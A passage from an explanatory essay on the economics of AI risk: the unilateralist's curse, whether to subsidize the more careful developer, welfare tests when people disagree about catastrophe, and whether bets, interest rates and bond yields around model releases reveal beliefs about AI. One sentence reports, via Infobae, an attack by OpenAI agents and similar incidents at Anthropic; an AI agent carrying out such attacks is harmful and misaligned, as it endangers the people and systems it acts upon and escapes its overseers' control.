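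The curse can also work against caution. If a pause needs every developer's consent, one developer who underestimates its value can block it. With five developers and a pause worth +1, the same calculation gives a 58% chance that at least one refuses.

Bostrom and his co-authors concede that people acting against the majority have often done good, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. A LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, goes further, arguing that social pressure and punishment already discourage people from acting alone, so a rule against it would hold back progress in most fields. The post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but considers lone altruists a minor factor there. They are harder to dismiss as a minor factor in AI, where the heads of leading companies say they are building it for the common good.

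### Who founds, funds and leaves AI companies

In most industries, overly optimistic founders do little harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that markets depend on people who back ideas that most others consider worthless. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if it might have side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Armstrong thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most where no such protection exists, as with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three.

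Optimists are also more likely to start companies. Suppose 1,000 potential founders assess a project whose true value is −1, with the same errors as before. About 160 think it is worthwhile and go into the business. Those 160 value it at about +0.5 on average, and all of them would vote to continue. Bostrom and his co-authors raise this as an objection to limiting the vote to those who can act, since people who thought the project was a bad idea never acquired the means to carry it out. Funding can select for optimism again, because founders raise money from the investors who believe in them most.

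People who become more worried may leave. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic saying that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Each departure like this leaves the remaining staff more optimistic on average. But the article also mentions an Anthropic safety leader who put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. The company evidently employs people who think AI is very dangerous, and they presumably work there because they think their presence makes it less so.

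### Whether to fund the more careful developer

An investor or government that trusts one developer more than its rivals might want to help it, for example with cheaper computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines when such help makes a disaster less likely. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and a disaster hurts everyone. The developers may disagree about how much a unit of computing power improves safety. The more safety-conscious developer is the one who thinks it improves safety less.

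If only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers disagree enough, a subsidy does more good when it goes to the developer who thinks safety is expensive. The other developer thinks safety is almost free and would spend very little on it.

When the disagreement is modest, the same subsidy can backfire, because the rival may cut its own safety spending to keep up. As a simpler example, suppose the careful developer's system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it won the race.

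| | Careful developer's chance of winning | Chance of a disaster if the rival wins | Overall chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Small subsidy, rival doesn't react | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Small subsidy, rival cuts safety | 60% | 40% | 22% |
| Large subsidy, rival cuts safety | 90% | 40% | 13% |

Jensen and colleagues also find that the case for the safety-conscious developer fails if every developer can cause a disaster, no matter who wins, because putting the careful one ahead then gives no protection from the others.

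They find that when one developer is more careful because it expects to suffer more from a disaster, it is safer under many assumptions to subsidize its less worried rival. The rival responds more to competition, so a lead lets it spend more on safety, while the worried developer won't cut much safety to catch up. Tan's model uses this kind of caution, with D measuring how bad a disaster would be.

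These findings come from solving the model numerically for many sets of assumptions, so they have not been proved to hold in general. In the model, developers know each other's beliefs exactly and value safety only because a disaster would harm them. A developer that cared only about safety would behave differently.

### Working to prove a belief right

Disagreement can also make people work harder because they want to convince each other. *The Disagreement Dividend* (Bonomi, 2024) models two colleagues who work on a project over two periods. The optimist thinks effort leads to breakthroughs, and the skeptic thinks it is wasted. This gives the optimist an added reason to work hard early, because a breakthrough would convince the skeptic, who would then start working too.

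Suppose a breakthrough is worth 1, the optimist thinks its probability equals the effort e, and effort costs 2e². An optimist paired with another optimist chooses an effort of 0.25. Paired with a skeptic, the optimist chooses

e = 0.25 × (1 + 0.25β)

in the first period, where β is how much each person gains from the other's success. If β is 1, effort rises to about 0.31. If the other person's success hurts by the same amount (β = −1), effort falls to about 0.19, because a breakthrough would persuade a competitor to start working. The skeptic never works harder because of the disagreement and may work less. If the two instead favor different technologies and β is positive, both work harder to prove their own choice right.

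Whether disagreement speeds up AI developers depends on what they would gain by changing each other's minds. A developer that shows a new way to build more capable AI helps its competitors do the same, which is a reason to try less hard or to keep quiet. Bonomi describes one exception, in which a developer that wanted its rival to stay skeptical would work harder because hard work made it more difficult to tell who was right.

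Safety methods are different because every developer benefits if its rivals' systems become less likely to cause a disaster. Disagreement about safety could therefore encourage useful research. But Amodei wants to prove that a careful company can also succeed commercially, which requires Anthropic to sell very capable AI, so the effort to convince rivals about safety may also speed up the race. Bonomi's model does not include disasters and has not been fitted to data on AI companies.

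### When a careful leader lowers the danger

A developer that really is more careful can make the world safer by taking a less careful rival's place. Suppose that in the example with p_self = 0.8 and p_rival = 0.7, both figures are correct and the rival is certain to deploy if the careful developer stays out. The chance of a disaster is 30% if the careful developer stays out and 25% if it joins the race with an even chance of winning.

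That is only true if the competition doesn't make either system less safe. If haste makes each system five percentage points less safe, the chance of a disaster returns to 30%. But for a prize of 20 and a catastrophe cost of 50, the developer will want to race until the loss of safety reaches about nine points, because it might win the prize. Between five and nine points, it races even though, by its own estimates, doing so makes a disaster more likely.

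A large lead helps more. Jensen and his co-authors find that a big enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its competitors fall too far behind to pressure it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, likewise note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed when the runner-up is far behind. No American developer seems to have such a lead, since Amodei says US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

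A careful company might also do good by changing how other companies behave. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's promise to admit independent evaluators, which followed Anthropic's proposal, is some evidence of such influence. Mowshowitz accepts that the effect is real but considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, so he doubts that spreading them makes up for a faster race.

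### Telling a justified belief from a self-serving one

The belief that a company should lead is convenient for its chief executive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. This is a reason to want better evidence, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong, since a company that really was safer would also profit from saying so.

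Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead several times, and that its "track record validates the overall strategy". Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Such sacrifices can be evidence that a developer is sincere, but a sincere developer can still overestimate its own safety.

A more demanding test is whether a developer steps back when a rival looks safer. In Tan's formula, a developer is less willing to race if it thinks its rival's system is safer than its own. If it thinks its own system is safe with probability 0.7 and its rival's with probability 0.8, a catastrophe cost of 50 raises its race threshold from about 14 to about 21. A developer that races to keep AI in the safest hands should be willing to say whose results would make it step back. The reasons Tan collects from Amodei, Musk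 and Altman all favor the speaker's own company.

It would also help to know what would change a developer's mind. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely nor why the company would notice if it couldn't. Some of Amodei's admissions are reasons not to be very confident. According to Infobae, he wrote that Anthropic had seen incidents similar to the OpenAI agents' attack, though less serious, and that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models.

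Outside evaluators could compare developers directly by running the same tests on each, but the results are less informative if developers choose which ones to publish. Suppose a safer developer passes an audit 80% of the time and an ordinary one 40% of the time. If a developer is equally likely to be either kind, one pass raises the probability that it is the safer kind to 67%. If it can commission three independent audits and publish only the best result, a published pass raises that probability to only 56%, because an ordinary developer will usually pass at least one of the three.

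Amodei's proposal addresses part of this problem. It would let evaluators working inside Anthropic publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavorable. Mowshowitz says developers have let evaluators in but have not given them access to everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets.

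## Whose beliefs decide whether investment was excessive

People who disagree about whether a careful company makes AI safer, as Amodei and Mowshowitz do, will also disagree about whether its spending is worthwhile. Economists have several tests for judging a project when people disagree like this, which differ mainly in whose probabilities they use. The same project can pass one test and fail another.

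### Two economists and a pillow

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. Joe thought there was a 90% chance that a pillow had a natural filling, and Bob put it at 10%. They agreed that the loser would pay the winner $100. The only way to find out was to cut the pillow open, and the winner would then spend $50 on a new one. Each expected to gain 0.9 × (100 − 50) − 0.1 × 100 = $35.

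Economists usually call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. When the outcome is uncertain, they let each person judge by their own beliefs. Moving from g to f is then an improvement if

E_i[u_i(f)] ≥ E_i[u_i(g)] for every person i

and the left side is strictly greater for at least one person. Here u_i measures how much person i values an outcome, and E_i is the average using that person's own probabilities. The pillow bet passes this test, as does any bet between willing people that affects nobody else. But Joe and Bob can't both have a 90% chance of winning, and together they are certain to lose $50.

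The overpriced data center from the earlier example also passes. It costs 60 and everyone expects it to return 50, but the builder makes a profit and each buyer expects to profit from the chance to resell it.

### Judging by a planner's beliefs

A government could use its own probabilities instead. Much of the research on biased investors assumes a planner who knows the correct probabilities, but Brunnermeier and his co-authors point out that a real planner usually finds it as hard as anyone else to tell which belief is right. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) examines which belief a planner should choose when people's beliefs conflict and may all be distorted.

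Consider a project that gains 50 if all goes well and loses 300 in a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is p, its expected value is

50(1 − p) − 300p = 50 − 350p

The project breaks even when the chance of harm, p, is 1/7, or about 14%. A planner who puts p at 1% will approve the project, and one who puts it at 30% will stop it, so people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about who should be the planner.

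### Waste under every belief

The belief-neutral test avoids this choice by using every participant's beliefs and every weighted average of them. If person i's probabilities are Π_i, the planner considers every mixture

Π_h = h₁Π₁ + h₂Π₂ + … + h_NΠ_N

where the weights h are zero or more and add up to 1. In one version of the test, the planner also gives each person's welfare a fixed weight λ_i. Option x is *belief-neutral superior* to option y if

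E_h[Σ λ_i u_i(x)] ≥ E_h[Σ λ_i u_i(y)] for every mixture h

and the left side is strictly greater for at least one mixture. The planner applies the same probabilities to everybody, so Joe and Bob can no longer both be likely winners. With equal weights, the $100 payment cancels out and the $50 for the pillow remains, so not betting is superior. The data center fails in the same way, because every mixture gives an expected loss of 10.

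A second version does not use the welfare weights. An outcome is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, for every mixture, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off when the planner judges everyone by that mixture. The alternative can differ from one mixture to the next. By Joe's beliefs, Joe gains $35 on average from the bet and Bob loses $85. Both would be better off if Bob paid Joe $80 and they left the pillow alone. By Bob's beliefs, both would be better off if Joe paid Bob instead.

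The dangerous project is harder to judge. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and a pessimist puts it at 30%. The project is worth 46.5 by the optimist's beliefs and −55 by the pessimist's. The test is inconclusive because the break-even chance, 1 in 7, lies between their estimates. Brunnermeier and colleagues get the same result in a variant of the pillow story, where Bob thinks the pillow is probably poisonous and getting rid of a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to society. Cutting it open then loses $35 on average by Joe's beliefs and gains $85 by Bob's.

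In such cases, they advise the planner not to intervene. For a dangerous AI project, that advice favors the optimist, because the developer can go ahead. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a different criterion, under which some restrictions on financial markets are desirable. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler describe an earlier version that ranks options by the worst expected result for the worst-off person over a set of possible beliefs. If the beliefs in that set put the risk anywhere from 1% to 30%, the dangerous project fails the criterion. But this amounts to letting the most pessimistic belief in the set decide.

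The answer depends on which beliefs the planner includes. If those beliefs ranged only from 15% to 30%, the project would fail the belief-neutral test, and if they ranged from 1% to 10%, it would pass. If they ranged from LeCun's near-zero estimate of existential catastrophe to Yampolskiy's 99%, the test could almost never settle whether a risk of that kind was worth taking. Brunnermeier and his co-authors allow a planner to exclude beliefs known to be wrong, but people who disagree about the danger will probably also disagree about which beliefs are wrong.

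### What else the belief-neutral test can settle

The test can settle a dispute about danger if people agree on the overall risk and disagree only about who will suffer it. Brunnermeier and colleagues give the example of motorists who know the average accident rate but don't wear seat belts because each expects to be spared. Similarly, suppose five developers agree that exactly one of them will have an accident costing it 50, but each is sure it will be one of the others. None will pay 4 for a safeguard against having the accident itself. The group loses 50 without safeguards but spends only 20 if all five buy them, so requiring them is better for the group under every developer's beliefs. Real AI developers also disagree about the overall risk, which limits where this argument applies.

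Speculation can also be useful by this test. In another of their examples, a company can pay for a good project only by selling an old asset. Buyers suspect the company knows something bad about the asset, so they offer too little. If nobody can sell short and some buyers are very optimistic, the price rises, the company sells, and the project goes ahead. Everyone agrees on what the new project is worth, so funding it counts as a gain under every belief.

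The test cannot detect a mistake that everyone shares. All the investors in Caballero's boom overestimate returns by the same amount, so their investment is sensible according to the only belief available to judge it by.

Investment can fail the test and still waste little. In Brunnermeier and colleagues' model of over-investment, a company chooses how much capacity n to build, and everyone expects each unit to return R − n after costs. Investors also know that their beliefs will diverge by δ once news arrives. The chance to resell adds δ/2 to the price of each unit, so the company builds (R + δ/2)/2 instead of the optimal R/2. Suppose R is 2 and δ is 0.4, as when good news moves one group to 90% and leaves the other at 50%. The company then builds 1.1 units instead of 1, which is 10% too much. The total expected return falls only from 1 to 0.99, because the extra capacity is only slightly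 unprofitable. The data center loses far more in proportion because none of it should have been built.

### Bets and shared risks

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, want to rule out bets without ruling out every trade between people who disagree. In one of their examples, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. In another, Ann and Bill bet $1 each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the chance at two-thirds and Bill at one-third. A standard economic model treats the two trades the same way, even though Ann and Bill can't both be right about the chance, while Alice and Bob can't be mistaken about their tastes.

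In a third trade, Agnes has an idea for a start-up and thinks it has a 90% chance of success. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he puts in the $1 million it needs in return for half of a possible $10 million profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, because Barry would invest if he thought the chance of success was anything above one in six, and Agnes gets rid of a risk she doesn't want to bear.

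By their definition, f *no-betting-Pareto dominates* g if two conditions hold:

1. Everyone involved prefers f by their own beliefs: E_i[u_i(f)] > E_i[u_i(g)].
2. There is a single set of probabilities p₀ by which everyone involved would also prefer f: E₀[u_i(f)] > E₀[u_i(g)].

A person is involved if the choice between f and g would matter to them in at least one possible outcome. The start-up passes the test, but the oil and pillow bets fail it because no shared belief would make both sides expect to win.

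The data center passes Gilboa and colleagues' test, even though it fails the belief-neutral test. Suppose everyone thought it had a 95% chance of being worth 100, whatever the news. At prices slightly below those in the example, the builder, the first buyer and any later buyer would all expect to gain. Nobody holds that belief, but Gilboa and colleagues allow any shared belief, on the grounds that if some people are wrong, all of them might be. If the shared belief had to lie within the range of beliefs that investors actually hold, the data center would fail.

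They acknowledge that this freedom would let any bet pass if someone added an outcome in which the trade brings everyone eternal bliss, even if nobody thought that outcome possible. An AI developer could do much the same by including an outcome in which AI makes everybody rich. Whoever applies the test therefore has to decide which outcomes to take seriously.

The dangerous project can also pass if the optimist pays the pessimist to consent. Suppose the optimist would gain 50 if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 150. The pessimist, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, expects to lose 45 and so accepts a payment of 46. The optimist, who puts it at 1%, expects a net gain of 49.5 − 1.5 − 46 = 2. Both now prefer to go ahead, and both would also expect to gain if they shared the optimist's estimate. By the pessimist's estimate, their combined expected loss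 is 55.

### Judging by results

An observer could also wait for the outcome before judging. The pillow bet loses $50 whatever the filling is, but whether the data center was excessive depends on whether demand arrives.

Results are a poor guide to whether the dangerous project was a good decision. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to judge it. Even if the pessimist is right, the project has a 70% chance of ending well and looking like a good decision. After a good outcome, an observer who had found the two estimates equally credible should raise the probability that the optimist is right only to 59%.

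| Test | Pillow bet | Data center | Dangerous project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own beliefs | Passes | Passes | Passes if the optimist pays the pessimist enough |
| A planner's beliefs | Fails | Passes if the planner puts the chance of demand above 60% | Passes if the planner puts the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 7 |
| Belief-neutral | Fails | Fails | No answer |
| No-betting | Fails | Passes | Passes if the optimist pays the pessimist enough |
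| Results | Fails | Passes if demand arrives | Passes if there is no catastrophe |

### When disagreement changes total investment

Disagreement can also change how much a whole economy invests. People who expect to win their bets will, on average, earn less on their savings than they expect. Expecting a high return could make them save more, because saving looks more rewarding, or less, because they think they can afford to spend more now. Which effect is larger depends on the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, a measure of how readily people put off spending when the return on saving rises.

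For example, suppose people divide their money between this year and next, and savings hold their value. With a standard utility function and no impatience, they save half. Now suppose each person is sure that betting against the others will turn every dollar saved into $1.50. If the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 2, they save 60%, and if it is 0.5, they save about 45%. On average the bets earn nothing, so people save too much in the first case and too little in the second.

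Walden and Heyerdahl-Larsen (2015), in *Efficiency and Distortions in a Production Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, found this pattern in a full model, with over-investment when the elasticity is high and under-investment when it is low. They also found that competitive markets with disagreement are always inefficient, because a planner could improve on them without deciding whose belief is correct. Brunnermeier and his co-authors give a numerical example in which two groups disagree about inflation and the elasticity is 2. Disagreement raises investment from 1.03 to 1.12. Each group later consumes either 1.09 or 0.20, depending on who was right. With shared beliefs, everyone would have been certain of consuming 0.61.

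Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2022) suggest in *Distortions and Efficiency in Production Economies with Heterogeneous Beliefs* that disagreement may help explain why people save so little. They mention both taxes and subsidies on investment as possible remedies, since the right one depends on whether investment is too high or too low. In an earlier version, they showed that taxing transactions can make people worse off when they face risks to their own incomes, presumably because the tax discourages insurance as well as betting.

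The speculative premium on AI assets is a separate effect that only raises investment. So disagreement could draw too much money into data centers while the economy as a whole invests too little.

### Objections to judging people's bets

In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading Motivated by Differences in Beliefs*, Duffie (2014) asks why society should stop two adults who know they disagree and want to bet anyway. His example is an investor who thinks a market is in a bubble and wants to trade with people who don't. If a regulator banned such trades, pessimists could no longer short AI companies, and by Miller's argument prices might rise further.

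Brunnermeier and colleagues reply that their test applies only when the planner is sure that somebody's beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence. They cite evidence that people invest heavily in their own employers or in companies close to their profession, and tend to lose money on these investments. Someone who wanted to spread risk would invest elsewhere, and someone with better information would make money, so distorted beliefs are the likely explanation. But people may also disagree because they reason correctly from different priors, and then the justification for overriding their beliefs is much weaker. Nobody has shown which kind of disagreement divides AI experts.

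Duffie also doubts that beliefs differ from tastes in a way that matters for policy. For example, someone who puts the chance of a crash at 20% makes the same choices as someone who puts it at 10% but values a dollar 2.25 times as much in a crash as otherwise. In general, if one person's probabilities are Q and another's are P, and both consider the same events possible, then

E_Q[v(X)] = E_P[v(X)Z]

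where v(X) is the value of an outcome and Z is the ratio of the two probabilities. An observer who sees only people's choices can't tell a different belief from a different taste.

Gilboa and his co-authors answer that people have other ways to find out. They can ask an expert how likely something is, but it makes little sense to ask an expert which fruit to prefer. This reply is convincing for AI risk because developers and their critics present their estimates as claims about the world and argue over the evidence.

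Enforcement is a more serious problem. Duffie notes that regulators would have to distinguish bets from hedging, trading on research, and dealing that keeps markets liquid. On an anonymous exchange, that may be impossible. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that a regulator could ask the parties to a large deal to name a shared set of probabilities under which none of them loses. The regulator wouldn't need to know what they really believe, but the overpriced data center would pass this test. The regulator could catch it with the belief-neutral test only by knowing what investors expected from holding the building to the end, which they may have good reason not to disclose.

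Another objection comes from a theorem in *Regulation based on differences in beliefs*. It concerns a regulator who meets three conditions:

- The regulator allows any trade between people with identical beliefs.
- The regulator also allows any combination of unrelated trades of that kind.
- If the regulator allows two unrelated trades together, it allows each of them alone.

Only a policy of allowing everything meets all three conditions. The no-betting test breaks the last one. Suppose Ann and Bill also have different tastes in fruit and combine their oil bet with a swap of apples for bananas. If both thought the odds on oil were even, the bet would be worth nothing to either of them, but each would still gain from the swap. The package therefore passes the test, although the bet alone fails. A regulator could examine each part separately, but would then have to give up one of the other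 conditions.

The no-betting test may also be too strict when people don't think in terms of a single probability, as Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*. Many people probably don't have a single probability in mind for AI catastrophe.

### People who never agreed to the project

Duffie defends betting only when the trades harm nobody else, and he agrees that harm to third parties matters for policy. An AI catastrophe would hurt many people who had no part in the investment.

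Suppose two partners put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and 30% and share the gain of 50 equally. In a catastrophe, each partner would lose 50 and outsiders would lose 200 in total, so the total loss is still 300. The pessimistic partner expects a net gain of 0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 50 = 2.5, so joins.

| Chance of a catastrophe | Partners together | Outsiders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48.5 | −2 | 46.5 |
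| 1 in 7 | 28.6 | −28.6 | 0 |
| 30% | 5 | −60 | −55 |

If only the partners count, the project passes the Pareto, belief-neutral and no-betting tests. If outsiders also count, the belief-neutral test is inconclusive, and the project passes the Pareto and no-betting tests only if the outsiders accept it. Gilboa and colleagues' definition of who is involved includes outsiders, because a catastrophe would leave them worse off even if nobody had consulted them.

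Outsiders who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% might accept a payment of a little over 2. Those who put it at 30% would want over 60, which is more than the project can earn. The partners would also have to pay in advance, because a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to make or receive the payment. Nobody can ask future generations what they would accept.

Partners may go ahead even if everyone agrees about the risk. If everyone put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, the partners would expect to gain 20 and outsiders to lose 40, so the project would fail the belief-neutral test. The partners would still want to build.

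The outsiders' refusal doesn't settle whether the investment was excessive either. Stopping the project would take an expected gain away from the partners, so neither stopping nor building is a Pareto improvement. The result depends on whether developers need the outsiders' consent. Outsiders bear the risk if developers may build unless someone stops them, but if developers need consent first, they have to buy it or give up the project. People who agree on every probability could still disagree about which rule is fair.

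## Whether prices and spending reveal what people believe

People who would refuse to bear the risk of an AI catastrophe usually have no say in whether companies build AI. They can still trade on their fears, and if enough of them did, everyone else would see the warning in market prices. The blog Strange Loop Canon discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's question of why people who expect AI to end the world don't act on that belief in the market.

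### Betting on the end of the world

A bet on extinction can't pay its winner, because the winner would be dead. The pessimist therefore has to get the money first.

Suppose an optimist gives a pessimist $100 today, and the pessimist promises to repay a larger sum in ten years if the world is still here. Either could otherwise earn 3% a year after inflation, which would turn $100 into $134.39. The optimist puts the chance of extinction by then at 1%, so he needs a repayment of at least 134.39/0.99, or about $136. The pessimist puts it at 30%, so he will promise up to 134.39/0.7, or about $192. Both would accept any repayment between those two amounts.

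But the pessimist gains only by spending the $100 before the disaster, and someone who has spent it may be unable to repay. If the optimist sees a 30% chance of default, the optimist will need a repayment of at least $194, which is more than a pessimist who intends to pay in full will promise. The optimist could demand collateral instead, but the pessimist would then have to set aside assets worth more than $100 for ten years and would have less to spend than before the bet.

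People who expect extinction can borrow from a bank without having to find an optimist who wants to bet. On a 30-year loan with equal yearly payments, someone who sees a 3% chance of extinction each year expects to make only about 19 of the 30 payments. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested in a blog post that philanthropists who expect advanced AI soon should borrow cheaply and spend the money now, for example on AI safety. However, banks limit loans according to income and property, and they charge individuals higher interest rates than governments pay. A few thousand worried people with large mortgages would also have no visible effect on interest rates, since the US Treasury alone has $31.8 trillion in marketable debt (Richter 2026, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*).

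### Betting on what comes first

A pessimist could also bet that other investors will become frightened before the disaster. The blog Strange Loop Canon suggests buying long-dated put options, or betting on higher interest rates or larger market swings. Some worried people got rich by buying Nvidia shares, but the blog points out that they were betting on AI being important, not deadly.

Such bets can bankrupt someone who is right. Suppose put options cost 2 a year and pay 30 in a year when investors panic about AI. If the chance of a panic is 10% a year, the options gain 1 a year on average. But there is a 48% chance that seven years pass without a panic, in which case the pessimist loses 14. And if the disaster comes without warning, the options never pay out. The blog's author tried to refute this last reason for not betting but ended up accepting it.

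Bets on policy avoid part of the problem because they can pay out in a world where humanity survives. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the United States suspends data center construction by 2030, and everyone puts the chance of that at 10%. A pessimist thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving with a suspension and a 60% chance without one. Money is useful to the pessimist only if humanity survives, so the contract is worth 0.1 × 0.9 = $0.09 to them, and a dollar kept is worth 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = $0.63. The pessimist will therefore pay up to 0.09/0.63, or about 14 cents, for a contract with a 10% chance of paying out. If the price rose to 14 cents, observers couldn't tell whether traders had become more afraid of AI or more confident that a suspension would happen.

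Long contracts also tie up money. Suppose a contract on some AI milestone in five years trades at 20 cents, and a trader thinks the true chance is 2%. Betting against the milestone costs 80 cents and returns 98 cents on average, a gain of about 23%. A government bond at 5% interest would gain 28% in the same time, so the trader won't correct the price unless the exchange pays interest on the stake.

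Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* gives this as one reason such markets are small. Another is that few companies want to insure themselves against AI's effects on jobs, so traders would have to bet mostly against each other. The existing questions are often crude, such as which company will have the best model at the end of June. A useful contract needs an outcome that anyone can check, a data series that will continue, a quantity too large for a trader to manipulate, and enough interest to attract bets. A contract on whether humans lose control of AI would fail the first condition. Official employment figures for an occupation could meet all four if someone paid to get trading started.

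### Why fast growth and doom should both raise interest rates

Beliefs can also affect prices through ordinary saving. Someone who expects to be rich in ten years gains little from an extra dollar then, and someone who expects to be dead gains nothing. Both will save less, and borrowers will have to offer a higher *real interest rate*, the rate after inflation, to attract money. This is the argument of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the paper that grew out of their post. In its simplest form,

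r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution from the previous section. The term ρ combines people's impatience with the yearly chance of extinction. The table sets impatience at 1% and σ at 1.

| What savers expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth of 2%, no chance of extinction | 3% |
| Growth of 30%, no chance of extinction | 31% |
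| Growth of 2%, a 5% chance of extinction every year | About 8% |
| Growth of 2%, a 20% chance of extinction spread over 30 years | 3.7% |

When they wrote the post, the 30-year US real interest rate had ended 2022 at 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly wrong.

The last row of the table shows that a moderate fear would change little. If savers accepted the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers and spread it over 30 years, it would add less than 0.2 percentage points. The effect would be even smaller if most investors didn't share the fear, because people influence prices in proportion to their wealth. If the owners of 2% of all wealth saw a 10% annual chance of extinction and everyone else saw none, the wealth-weighted average would be 0.2%.

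A catastrophe that leaves survivors has the opposite effect. People who expect to live through hard times save more, which lowers interest rates. Uncertainty about growth does the same. With normally distributed growth, the formula becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

where Var is the variance of growth. If AI raises expected growth from 2% to 4% but also leaves savers unsure of it by 20 percentage points (one standard deviation), the rate stays at 3%.

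Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept a version of this point. If AI creates new goods that people badly want, perhaps treatments for aging, even the rich will have a reason to save.

One test of the link between expected growth and real interest rates compared growth forecasts with yields on inflation-protected government bonds in several countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth estimate by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about 0.56 points on average. But changes in expected growth accounted for only 2–10% of the changes in real rates.

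The evidence on extinction is indirect. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The studies of nuclear fears during the Cold War are less helpful, partly because the post and the paper describe them differently. According to the post, people who feared war saved less, but according to the paper, Americans saved more when fear was high, while countries with more fear saved less.

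### Real rates in late 2026

Real rates have risen a lot since then. On November 23, 2026, inflation-protected Treasury bonds yielded 2.58% over five years, 2.78% over ten and 3.19% over thirty, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). Four days earlier, the Treasury sold ten-year bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, which *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) calls the highest at such an auction since July 2002.

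The 30-year rate has about doubled since the end of 2022, rising by 1.6 points. The simple formula gives the same rise whether investors expect growth to be 1.6 points faster or expect a 1.6% yearly chance of extinction, which adds up to 38% over 30 years.

AI may also have had little to do with the rise in real yields. Richter reports that the 30-year real yield was −0.6% at the end of 2021. So it rose by more than two points in 2022, when the Federal Reserve was ending its bond purchases and ChatGPT was available only for the last month. Richter attributes the high yields of July 2026 to inflation fears and new government debt. A second German report, also titled *US-Anleihen* (2026), attributes a quarter-point rise within one week of November to expectations of tighter Federal Reserve policy. That rise is larger than the one the researchers' median estimate of extinction risk would produce.

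AI can raise interest rates even if savers never think about AI. Mint's *Inflation protection is on sale* lists the industry's enormous need for financing among the possible causes of high rates. If that is the cause, high rates are a sign that companies are building, and don't show whether savers expect wealth or disaster.

### Bond yields around new AI models

One way to avoid these other influences is to look at how prices change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The figures here come from the paper's July 2026 revision.

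They found that yields fell, by more than 0.1 points at some maturities. The decline usually began in the two or three weeks before a release and lasted about six weeks after it. To check whether this was chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. A fall this large would be unusual by chance when counting 15 trading days on each side of a release (p = 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested), but not when counting 30 (p = 0.132).

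They then divided the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, moved their date for general AI closer or further away around the time of each release. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved closer, and showed no reliable change around the 13 where it moved further away. Nvidia's share price showed no lasting pattern around either group.

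Good news about AI lowered interest rates, although the simple theory predicts a rise. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, an average AI release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering.

Bond prices can show that the second explanation isn't enough. Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds both become worthless in either extreme outcome, so a change in the probability of either outcome should move their prices by the same proportion. But long-term ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-protected ones.

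Several economists have since proposed ways in which yields could fall while investors become more optimistic about AI:

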